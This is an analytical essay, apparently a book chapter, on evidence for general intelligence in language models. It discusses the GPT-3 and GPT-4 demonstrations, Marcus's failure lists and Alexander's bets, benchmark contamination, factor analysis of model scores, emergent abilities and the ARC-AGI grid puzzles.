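Deep Blue and AlphaGo could each play one game. When OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, people were impressed that a single network could do so many different things. A developer quoted in *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* tweeted, "Playing with GPT-3 feels like seeing the future." Critics replied with easy questions that the model had answered absurdly. Much of the public argument about language models still consists of single examples like these.

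### GPT-3 and learning from the prompt

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, pointed out that people need only an instruction or a couple of examples to attempt a new language task, and tested whether GPT-3 could manage with as little. One of their tasks was to remove stray symbols from a word. A prompt for it might look like this:

```
Remove the extra symbols from each word.
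h/a!r.v-e s!t = harvest
m.o!u/n-t a!i.n = mountain
l!a.n/t-e r!n =
```

The correct continuation is "lantern". If the model has picked up the pattern in the earlier lines, "lantern" becomes the most probable next word.

Brown and colleagues called this few-shot learning when the prompt held as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100. A one-shot prompt has one example, and a zero-shot prompt has only the instruction. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The few-shot score matched or beat those of the best models trained specifically for these questions and tested without being able to look anything up. Larger models gained more from the examples than smaller ones. GPT-3 still struggled with some tests of reading comprehension and of judging whether one statement follows from another.

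The model seemed to be learning new tasks on the spot, and Chollet defines intelligence in terms of how efficiently a system learns, so people understandably took this for a first sign of generality. Brown and colleagues claimed less, and left open in a footnote whether GPT-3 learned a task from the prompt or recognised one it had met in training. Garbled words and their corrections are common online, so the model may only be using the examples above to identify a familiar task.

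The pseudonymous blogger nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, favoured the recognition explanation, citing experiments in which another blogger, janus, found that further examples stopped helping once an instruction was clear enough. A single example sometimes made a translation worse, because the model treated the example's content as relevant to the new sentence. The improvement from 64.3% to 71.2% may therefore partly reflect better guesses about what the tester wanted.

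According to nost, GPT-3 also did only about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained on each task. That is a good reason not to read the scores as a new level of skill. It doesn't count much against partial generality, though, because GPT-3 didn't need separate training for each task. The blogger later stopped endorsing some of the post, including a claim that nobody knew a better way to test such models.

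The wording of a prompt can also hide an ability. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) reports that large models can solve reasoning problems with decent accuracy, without any examples in the prompt, when "Let's think step by step" is added before the answer. A tester who left out those words could have concluded that the model could not reason.

### "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

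The best-known demonstrations came from Microsoft, OpenAI's partner. Its researchers began experimenting with an early version of GPT-4 in 2022, and in March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They claimed that GPT-4 had "a form of general intelligence", which it showed through core mental capabilities such as reasoning, creativity and deduction. They also cited its breadth, saying it could solve "novel and difficult tasks" in mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law, psychology and other fields without special prompting (quoted in Axios, *Where AI evolves from here*, 2023).

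In one demonstration, researchers asked GPT-4 for a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. The eggs make this hard because they roll and break. According to Metz (2023), in *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, GPT-4's answer was to put the eggs on the book in three rows with space between them. This is clever because nine eggs in a square can share the weight of something flat.

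In another demonstration, GPT-4 drew a unicorn in TikZ, a language for drawing pictures with code. The model had to turn its knowledge of what a unicorn looks like into instructions for lines and shapes. Bubeck said he was "awestruck", according to Fox Business' *Microsoft researchers say GPT-4 shows 'sparks' of human-level performance*. His colleague Peter Lee, who led research at Microsoft, recalled being very sceptical at first, then feeling frustration, annoyance and "maybe even fear".

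Bubeck and colleagues called GPT-4 a significant step towards AGI and an early but "still incomplete" version of it. They acknowledged that GPT-4 had not mastered planning on complex tasks, and they did not claim that human-level general intelligence had arrived. Hendrycks and colleagues later gave GPT-4 a score of 27 out of 100, which is compatible with "incomplete" but low enough to make "early version" seem generous.

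Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, saw the paper as a company using the format of research for publicity, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft says new AI exhibits signs of human-like reasoning abilities*. He pointed out that the paper acknowledges in its introduction that its approach is subjective and informal and may not meet rigorous scientific standards. Bubeck and Lee told the New York Times, in a report that Khaleej Times reprinted as *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, that they were unsure how to describe the system's behaviour and chose the title "Sparks of AGI" to capture other researchers' imagination, which lends some support to Sap's criticism.

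Outsiders could not check the results either, because Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 from before OpenAI trained it to avoid hate speech and misinformation. Microsoft said the public version was less powerful. If someone tried the egg puzzle on the public version and got a bad answer, they could not tell whether the researchers had picked a lucky result or the public version was worse.

Gary Marcus's objection in *Pride goes before destruction, a haughty spirit before a fall* is probably the most damaging. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training data, so nobody outside the company could judge how new the "novel" tasks were. If the data contained many drawings of animals in TikZ, the unicorn is less impressive. Marcus also asked whether a calculator could count as an early yet incomplete AGI, but that comparison is weak because a calculator has none of the breadth that Bubeck and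 colleagues described.

The early GPT-4 is now far behind the leading systems, so it hardly matters whether it deserved its title. But companies' demonstrations are still hard to check. OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes solution, like the early GPT-4 results, came from a model that outsiders could not use.

### Marcus and Davis's list

In August 2020, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a list of GPT-3's failures in the MIT Technology Review article *GPT-3, Bloviator*. They mostly gave the model the beginnings of short stories to continue. In one, you pour a glass of cranberry juice and absent-mindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. You have a cold and can't smell it, but you are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

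In another story, a dining table is too wide for a doorway. GPT-3 suggested cutting the door in half with a table saw and removing the top half. Marcus and Davis also asked it where their clothes were after they had left them at the dry cleaner's, and it answered, "I have a lot of clothes." They found such mistakes in every kind of reasoning they tried, including biological, physical, social and psychological, and concluded that GPT-3 "learns correlations between words, and nothing more".

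The mistakes show that GPT-3 was unreliable, but they aren't enough to support the conclusion about correlations. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to continue texts, not to give correct answers, and a character in a story who sniffs a drink and can't smell anything is often about to be poisoned. GPT-3 may have encoded the fact that grape juice is harmless and still predicted a death because it fit the story.

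Marcus and Davis reported some evidence for this themselves. When they turned the juice story into a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". They argued that users can't know in advance which wording will work. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on the model, but it doesn't show that the model lacked the knowledge.

We also can't tell from the list how often GPT-3 failed. Marcus and Davis said they had designed the prompts to be hard. They first tried them on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped those that got reasonable answers, without keeping a record. They had little opportunity for a larger test because OpenAI had not given them access to GPT-3, and a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, had to run the prompts for them.

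### What happened to the listed failures

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *My Bet*, gave an advanced version of GPT-3 the prompts that earlier models had failed. Nine came from a list Marcus had made for GPT-2 in January 2020, and the new model got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly Alexander marked them. It scored four and a half out of six on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. It now took the legs off the table and said the clothes were at the dry cleaner's. Alexander did not mark especially strictly, since he gave the half mark for an answer in which a lawyer wore a bathing suit to court but had an apology ready.

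The following year, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) reported that GPT-4 had answered all 15 correctly, so every failure Alexander had picked from Marcus's lists had disappeared within about three years.

OpenAI may have trained its models on the published examples. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?*, a March 2022 post on a statistics blog, described a change in GPT-3's answers to a question about a meaningless correlation involving Donald Trump's tweets. The model had previously produced elaborate invented explanations, but now it gave the same sensible answer every time, "There is no known reason for this correlation." This uniformity would fit a handwritten correction, but it could also come from general training to be more cautious or from a setting that makes the model always choose the most probable words.

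Alexander checked for this by testing a similar example alongside each of Marcus's prompts, and concluded that OpenAI had not added Marcus's examples by hand. A reader of the GPT-4 post reworded a couple of the items and got equally good answers. Another reader pointed out that web pages about these failures mostly contained the models' wrong answers, so training on them wouldn't obviously teach GPT-4 the right ones. But training examples written by OpenAI for that purpose could have. Davis had told Marcus that the company was adding users' experiments to its training data.

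Memorising 15 answers would not explain success on the new variants, so I think the improvement was probably real. But these checks were too few and informal to show how far it extended. Studies that systematically alter familiar questions provide much better evidence on that.

It is also doubtful that size alone fixed the failures, though Alexander's full title, "AI Size Solves Flubs", suggests it did. Marcus referred to the improved GPT-3 as InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. That training alone could make a model answer a question about dry cleaning instead of continuing it as a story. According to *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, by 2025 reasoning models, which had extra training by reward, were much better at many tasks on such lists because they could double-check their work. Marcus argued in Fortune (2025) that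 the "pure scaling" of data and computation might be hitting a wall. He could be right about that even though the failures kept disappearing.

Alexander argued that Marcus had not yet identified a failure that lasted, but he did not think the reruns had proved Marcus wrong. The chatbot Eliza, he reasoned, would still not be intelligent if someone stopped it from replying "Hello" as if a conversation were just beginning when a user said it an hour in.

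In reply, Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find plenty of reasoning failures within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4. Alexander, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, declined because he expected them to succeed. Both men expected the model to make mistakes, but Marcus thought these showed the lack of any real model of the world, while Alexander thought they might be what a weaker version of the same ability looks like. Alexander put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%, and nobody would conclude that she lacked some essential part of human intelligence. One child is a very small sample, but the example shows why a low score alone doesn't prove that an ability is missing.

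### The bet on pictures

Alexander made a bet with one of his readers, Vitor, about AI-generated pictures. In 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could produce all the objects in a description but often combined them wrongly. If you asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor thought that truly solving this was "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI. Alexander expected the problem to disappear with a few months of research.

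They agreed on five descriptions and $100. The best image model available on 1 June 2025 would make ten pictures for each description, and Alexander would win if at least three of the five had one picture that was correct in every detail. Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, recounts the results:

| Date | Model | Descriptions drawn correctly | Who judged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
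| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander; Gwern agreed that he had won |

Alexander had declared victory in September 2022, claiming that Imagen had drawn three of the five scenes correctly. His readers objected, and graders from Surge AI, a company that evaluates AI output, accepted only one. He was right about the outcome but much too optimistic about how soon it would come. Vitor was wrong that drawing the scenes required a human-level AI, and this mistake matters more for the canary claim. GPT-4o was not a human-level AI, and it drew all five on the first try.

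In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded that Alexander had won but denied that the models had mastered compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed all four times. He also objected that anyone could have trained a model on descriptions that had been public for three years.

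Alexander had also found a limit. He asked GPT-4o for a picture of a fox in lipstick with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. GPT-4o couldn't get it quite right. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long description after hearing it once, but admitted that he couldn't prove the comparison was correct.

Marcus predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Alexander had given a 66% chance that by 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning. Beating a ten-year-old on questions like Marcus's was one example of what would qualify. Neither deadline had passed by late 2026, and both predictions could come true.

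### What a single case can establish

One success shows that something is possible if the tester reports it honestly and nobody secretly helped the model. It can also refute a universal claim, as GPT-4o's pictures refuted the claim that only human-level AI could draw such scenes. One failure can refute a universal claim too, as GPT-3's story about someone who dies after drinking juice refuted the claim that GPT-3 always understood everyday situations, though few people believed that.

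Cases are much worse at showing how often a model succeeds. The terms of the bet illustrate this well. Suppose a model draws each scene correctly only one time in ten, and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one correct picture in ten attempts is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

With a 65% chance of success on each of the five descriptions, the model would have about a 77% chance of getting at least three right and winning the bet, even though nine out of ten of its pictures would be wrong. GPT-4o was evidently more accurate than the bet required, since it succeeded on the first try each time.

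The same problem affects lists of failures. Marcus found half a dozen in less than an hour, but a model that answers 95% of prompts correctly will still fail six times in 120 on average, and a critic who knows its weak points will need far fewer prompts to find six failures. GPT-4o's four failures on his stage prompt are more informative, at least about that prompt. If it had a 50% chance of drawing the scene correctly on each attempt, it would fail four times in a row only about 6% of the time.

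A single output also doesn't show how the model produced it. GPT-4 might have solved the egg puzzle by reasoning about weight and balance, or by adapting a similar puzzle from its training data. New mathematical results are better evidence of reasoning, because a model can't copy a proof that nobody has written. But we couldn't use even a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis to estimate how often the same model gives bad advice about moving a table.

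## Scores across many tests and the search for a common factor

A benchmark with hundreds or thousands of questions can show how often a model succeeds, which a single example can't. High scores on many benchmarks are stronger evidence of generality than a high score on one, since a trick that works on one test rarely works on the others. Success on fifty tests of law, arithmetic, programming and reading looks like good evidence of partial generality, provided that the questions weren't in the model's training data and the tests measure different things.

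### From GLUE to FrontierMath

The General Language Understanding Evaluation (GLUE), whose name Mitchell criticised, appeared in 2018 and combined nine language tasks into one score. Models passed the human score in about a year. Researchers released a harder version, SuperGLUE, in 2019, and by early 2021 models had passed the human score on that too.

Later tests moved from ordinary language to specialist knowledge. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-written questions from many academic fields. When the exam came out in early 2025, the leading models answered fewer than 10% correctly. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2%, according to the AGI Society, although it used tools.

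FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) puts the best score at the test's launch in July 2025 at about 5%. Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. The early score and Astra's come from different versions of the test, because in June 2026 Epoch AI, the research organisation behind it, dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But the corrections can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a model that solved 5% of the whole set would have solved only about 9% of the sound ones.

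*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) observes that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. FrontierMath Tier 4 has reached that point, but Humanity's Last Exam and several tests of practical computer work have not. OpenAI's own figures for Astra, which the AGI Society collected, include 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

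### Contamination

A high score is misleading if the model has already seen the questions. Researchers call the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data contamination. Suppose 30% of a test's questions have leaked onto the internet with their answers, and a model has memorised them all. If it can solve 40% of the remaining questions, its score will be:

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58

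The model appears to have a 58% success rate, but on new questions of the same kind it would get 40%.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that AI companies sometimes "juice" their results by training on data very similar or identical to the tests. They recommend slightly rewording the test questions or replacing them with similar ones. Keeping a test secret also helps, but a developer can still pay people to write thousands of problems in the same style. A model trained on those problems would have a real skill, though perhaps a narrower one than the test's name suggests.

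Scores also depend on how testers run the model. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI revised five of Astra's published figures after launch. A difference of a few points between two models therefore means little unless the same people tested both in the same way.

### The common factor in people

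Even genuine high scores on many tests could come from one broad ability or from many narrow ones. Psychologists have long faced the same problem with people. They found that scores on very different mental tests correlate. For example, people with large vocabularies also tend to do better at puzzles with shapes. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation for people at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

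The simplest explanation is a common factor, one underlying variable that influences every score. In its one-factor form, the theory is:

zᵢⱼ = λⱼ × gᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is person i's score on test j, in standard deviations above or below the average, and gᵢ is the person's level on the common factor. The loading, λⱼ, measures how strongly scores on test j depend on that factor, and eᵢⱼ covers everything else, including luck and skills specific to that test.

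Suppose vocabulary has a loading of 0.8, arithmetic 0.7 and shape puzzles 0.6. Someone one standard deviation above average on the factor should, on average, score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 standard deviations above average on the three tests. If the leftover parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings:

- vocabulary and arithmetic: 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56
- vocabulary and shape puzzles: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
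- arithmetic and shape puzzles: 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42

Nobody can observe g directly, so researchers estimate each test's loading from the correlations between tests. In this example, 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, which is the square of vocabulary's loading and the share of the variation in vocabulary scores that the factor explains. The shares for the other two tests are 49% and 36%, so the factor explains about half of the variation overall. In real data on people, the general factor explains 40% to 50%.

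### The same method applied to language models

To apply this method to AI, researchers treat each model as a person and each benchmark as a mental test. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, did this with models released between 2020 and early 2023. Ilić and Gignac used a much larger set of models, taken from a public website in March 2024. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) repeated the exercise with other collections of scores.

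| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82%, by three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66%, by one factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75%, by one factor |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90%, by one factor |

Scores on different tests correlate even more strongly across models than across people. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), which reviews this research, reports an average correlation of 0.73 for Ilić and Gignac's tests.

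The studies disagree about how many factors there are. Burnell and colleagues found three, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word). Ilić and Gignac found a general factor and a smaller one that combined specialist knowledge with reading and writing. Some disagreement is unsurprising, because the result depends on which tests and models are included. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a programming test and a test of hard general knowledge, which would suggest that the two skills are nearly independent. But some correlations in that paper use as few as five models, so this one may be due to chance.

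It is also hard to say what counts as a separate model. Of the 29 models Burnell and colleagues studied, 17 came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere, and several were different sizes of the same system. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates until 591 remained, partly by checking for names that were too similar. Comparing names is a crude method, but they got much the same results when they kept 1,599 or 2,415 models.

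In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan (2024) used about 100 public models and found that a few underlying dimensions were enough to predict how models would do on complex tasks. For example, scores on simpler tests precisely predicted how well GPT-4 would work as an agent.

Epoch AI goes further and gives each model a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho and colleagues needed a way to compare models that had never taken the same tests, so they estimated the ability of every model and the difficulty of every test together. Methods of this kind typically use a formula like this one:

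expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a determines how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and with a = 1, a model two units above the difficulty should score 88%. If an old model took tests 1 and 2 and a new one took tests 2 and 3, their results on test 2 put all three tests on the same scale.

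The tests cover coding, mathematics, agents' tasks, knowledge and writing. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026). Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives Astra a score of 167, nearly as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is good evidence that models are still improving quickly on such tests. The scale doesn't measure how far models are from people, because both fixed points are models and no point marks the human level.

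### What a factor across models can mean

A common factor describes differences between models, so finding one doesn't show that any single model has a general ability. Large towns have more dentists and more bakers than small towns, so the two numbers correlate strongly, even though neither skill helps with the other. Similarly, a larger language model might just have room for more separate tricks, some for arithmetic and others for law. Larger models would then score higher on every test, and a researcher would find a strong common factor, even though each trick helped with only one kind of question.

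Burnell and colleagues published enough numbers for a rough check of this explanation. In their data, comprehension and reasoning correlate at 0.51. Model size (the logarithm of the number of parameters) correlates at 0.70 with comprehension and 0.51 with reasoning. If size were the only thing connecting the two abilities, you would expect a correlation of 0.70 × 0.51, or about 0.36. The standard formula for removing the influence of size gives:

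(0.51 − 0.70 × 0.51) / √((1 − 0.70²) × (1 − 0.51²)) ≈ 0.25

So about half of the correlation disappears, and with only 29 models the remaining 0.25 could easily be due to chance. The amount of training text had almost no correlation with any of the three factors, but this doesn't rule out an effect, because most of the models for which it was known had trained on similar amounts.

Ruan's results also fit an explanation based on resources, in which families of models differ only in how efficiently they turn computation into capability. Leaked test questions could strengthen the common factor too, because training on more of the internet exposes a model to more of the answers to every public test.

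None of this rules out a general ability. The studies of model internals described earlier found that a model used the same representations in several different operations, which separate tricks would not explain. Even a factor that only reflects computation would matter for the forerunner claim. If training a language model with more computation improves it at law, programming and arithmetic together, it is progressing in a way that game-playing programs such as AlphaZero never did.

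Burnell and colleagues' results give less support to the idea that better word prediction brings better reasoning. The correlation between language modelling and reasoning was only 0.22, and the true value may be zero. Models with further training to follow instructions tended to reason better but predict ordinary text worse. This is consistent with the theory that pretraining builds knowledge, but once developers have trained a model further, how well it predicts text is a poor guide to how well it reasons.

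Gilles Gignac and Eva Szodorai have proposed defining AGI by positive correlations between test scores, at any level of performance. They argue that people don't need high scores to have general intelligence, so a weak AI system could have it too. This resembles Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's separation of generality from level, and it makes the claim of partial generality easy to satisfy. Ilić and Gignac described their own finding more cautiously, as "artificial general ability", and left open whether the models had intelligence or only achievement, meaning skills acquired through training.

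Factor analysis also can't detect an ability that all language models lack. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with anything and the test drops out of the analysis. The missing ability therefore never weakens the common factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* raises a related worry about its own result, that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing. To find missing abilities, researchers have to start with a list of what people can do.

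### Ten abilities and their scores

Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI provides such a list. They divide the 10 points for each ability among narrower skills.

| Ability | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Decoding words, understanding documents | 6 | 10 |
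| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, planning, working out rules | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and rearranging a short list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising, drawing and mentally rotating things | 0 | 4 |
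| Auditory processing | Recognising speech, keeping a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, reacting, comparing numbers | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues divide the 10 points for reasoning into 2 for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for understanding what other people know or believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. GPT-5 scored 7, losing 2 points on induction and the point for adaptation. Their example of an adaptation task is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by an unstated rule, learns only whether each choice was right, and has to notice when the rule changes.

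The 30-point gain was uneven across abilities. Twelve points came from handling images and sound, which the tested version of GPT-4 could not do at all, and another 13 came from reasoning and mathematics. Memory retrieval and speed improved no more than memory storage did, and both models scored 0 out of 4 for avoiding invented facts.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks but don't supply a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time, which makes contamination less of a problem but leaves more to the grader's judgement. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that human psychology can't settle how to adapt tests for machines, which memory aids to allow or how to combine the ten scores.

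The total depends heavily on how the scores are combined. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine that is only as good as its weakest part, yet they add the scores, which lets strong abilities make up for weak ones. If they multiplied the scores, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero, and the total would not show the progress between them. They acknowledge that a total can mislead, and recommend reporting all ten scores.

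The ten categories also come from tests of people, whereas Burnell and colleagues found only three factors in language models. The categories are a sensible checklist for deciding whether a system matches an educated adult, but a model's skills need not group together as a person's do, as GPT-4's scores for writing and letters showed.

In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100 was unlikely within the next year. Their website still lists no model newer than GPT-5.

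### GPT-6 Astra and other proposed tests

A week after OpenAI launched Astra, the AGI Society compared the model's published results with the main tests researchers have proposed for general intelligence. It concluded that there is "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". Its list of tests begins with Turing's imitation game and includes the Wozniak Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the Nilsson Employment Test, which measures whether a machine can do the jobs people are paid for.

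Many of these proposals have no result for Astra. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't account for, the Society cites earlier GPT models. That is reasonable if each new model keeps its predecessor's abilities, but OpenAI also changes a model's behaviour through later training, so nobody can be sure without testing Astra itself. The declarations of September 2026 therefore went well beyond what anyone had measured, although the missing results don't show that Astra would fail.

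Marcus and Brundage's list of ten tasks gives a clearer but less independent result. According to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, Marcus judged that Astra met only one or two of the ten, far below the eight he and Brundage had asked for. Marcus had helped write the test and had a stake in the argument, so someone else should repeat the assessment.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

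The gaps in these profiles would be less discouraging if models sometimes gained abilities without warning as they grew, and in 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that they do. They called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that on tasks given in a prompt, models perform no better than chance up to a certain size and then do much better.

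*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites three-digit addition as an example. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right and one with 13 billion got 8%, but one with 175 billion got 80%.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring rule can create such jumps. Most tests of addition give no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. Suppose the answers have three digits, and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p³. Working backwards from the three scores gives:

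| Parameters | Whole answers right | Digits right, if p³ holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

The second model is about twice as large as the first, and the last is more than 13 times larger than the second. The share of correct whole answers rises by about 6 points per doubling in size between the first two models, and by about 19 points per doubling after that. The share of correct digits rises by about 19 points per doubling at first and then by about 13. So progress seems to speed up when whole answers are scored, but looks steady, with a slight slowdown, when digits are scored. Real errors aren't independent, since a mistake in carrying can spoil the next digit, but the example shows how a strict scoring rule can hide early progress.

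This explanation doesn't cover every case. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a direct test on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The researchers recorded the probability a model assigned to the correct option, which can improve gradually even while the model's first choice remains wrong. They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities. With four options, a model that gives each one 25% has a Brier score of 0.75. If it gives the correct option 40% and the others 20% each, the score improves to 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48. Both measures still improved abruptly once the model's pretraining loss fell below a threshold.

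*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues' conclusion that the supposed new abilities of large language models come from a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from the prompt. On this view, a large model does better at many tasks because it makes better use of examples, not because it has acquired a separate ability for each task.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this research, discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if it improves smoothly under a finer measure. The answer may not matter to someone who needs correct sums, because a calculator that gets 43% of digits right is useless. It matters more for forecasting AGI. If the improvement is smooth, early measurements can help predict later abilities, and Ruan found that several supposedly emergent abilities were predictable from small models.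 If the jumps are real, current failures are weaker evidence about future models, and neither optimists nor sceptics can extrapolate with much confidence.

### A stricter meaning of emergence

Mitchell and David Krakauer, who introduced the canary label, argue in a 2025 paper with the neuroscientist John Krakauer that the whole dispute about jumps misuses the word "emergence". In physics, a property emerges, suddenly or gradually, when a system with many parts can be described in a new, simpler way that still predicts its behavior. For example, an engineer can predict how water flows from its mass and pressure without following each molecule.

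For a language model, Krakauer and colleagues would require more than a high score, however quickly the model reached it. They would want evidence that the network had formed compact internal concepts and used them to succeed at a task. One possible example they give is OthelloGPT, a small network that developed an internal representation of the Othello board after researchers trained it only on sequences of legal moves. They consider this promising but unproven, because a later study interpreted the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the network used it to choose moves. Experiments by Gurnee and colleagues in 2026 provide stronger evidence that a model uses its internal concepts, since suppressing them made its reasoning worse.

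Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A calculator has many capabilities, but it can't notice that two of them are alike and adapt one to a new purpose. A physicist who knows that gravity weakens with the square of distance can apply the same idea to light or electric charge. The researchers define intelligence as doing more with less in this way, and argue that developers who train ever larger models to beat benchmarks have mostly been adding capabilities.

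Their distinction is useful, but their definition is demanding. A machine that matched people at every task could fail to count as intelligent because it used too much energy or too many parameters. That machine would be an AGI under a definition based on what a system can do, like Hendrycks and colleagues'. The two views are closer on today's models, because a system that learns efficiently should cope with tasks unlike any it has practised, and most benchmarks don't test for that.

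## Tasks designed to be new: the ARC-AGI tests

The ARC-AGI tests are the best-known attempt to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks. Chollet designed the first one in 2019 around his view that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns. In his view, skill that comes from built-in knowledge or unlimited practice is therefore weak evidence of intelligence. His definition also accounts for how hard it is to generalize from past experience to the new tasks.

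A fair comparison between people and machines therefore needs tasks that depend as little as possible on what either has already learned. According to *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), Chollet's test draws on the hypothesis that people have "core knowledge" from birth or early childhood, on which all later learning builds. This knowledge includes small numbers, basic geometry and the idea that objects persist.

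*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a question-and-answer discussion, questions whether learning efficiency covers everything people mean by "intelligence", but accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of it. Even on this weaker view, the tests are relevant to the canary claim.

### A grid puzzle

Each ARC-AGI-1 task has a few pairs of coloured grids and a test grid. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to the test grid. The answer counts only if every cell is right.

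Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, describe a simple task in which every row of a 3×3 grid contains one grey cell. Its examples might look like this, with # for grey and R, Y and G for red, yellow and green:

```
Example 1             Example 2             Test
. . #  ->  G G G      . # .  ->  Y Y Y      # . .  ->  ?
. # .  ->  Y Y Y      . . #  ->  G G G      # . .  ->  ?
# . .  ->  R R R      . . #  ->  G G G      . # .  ->  ?
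```

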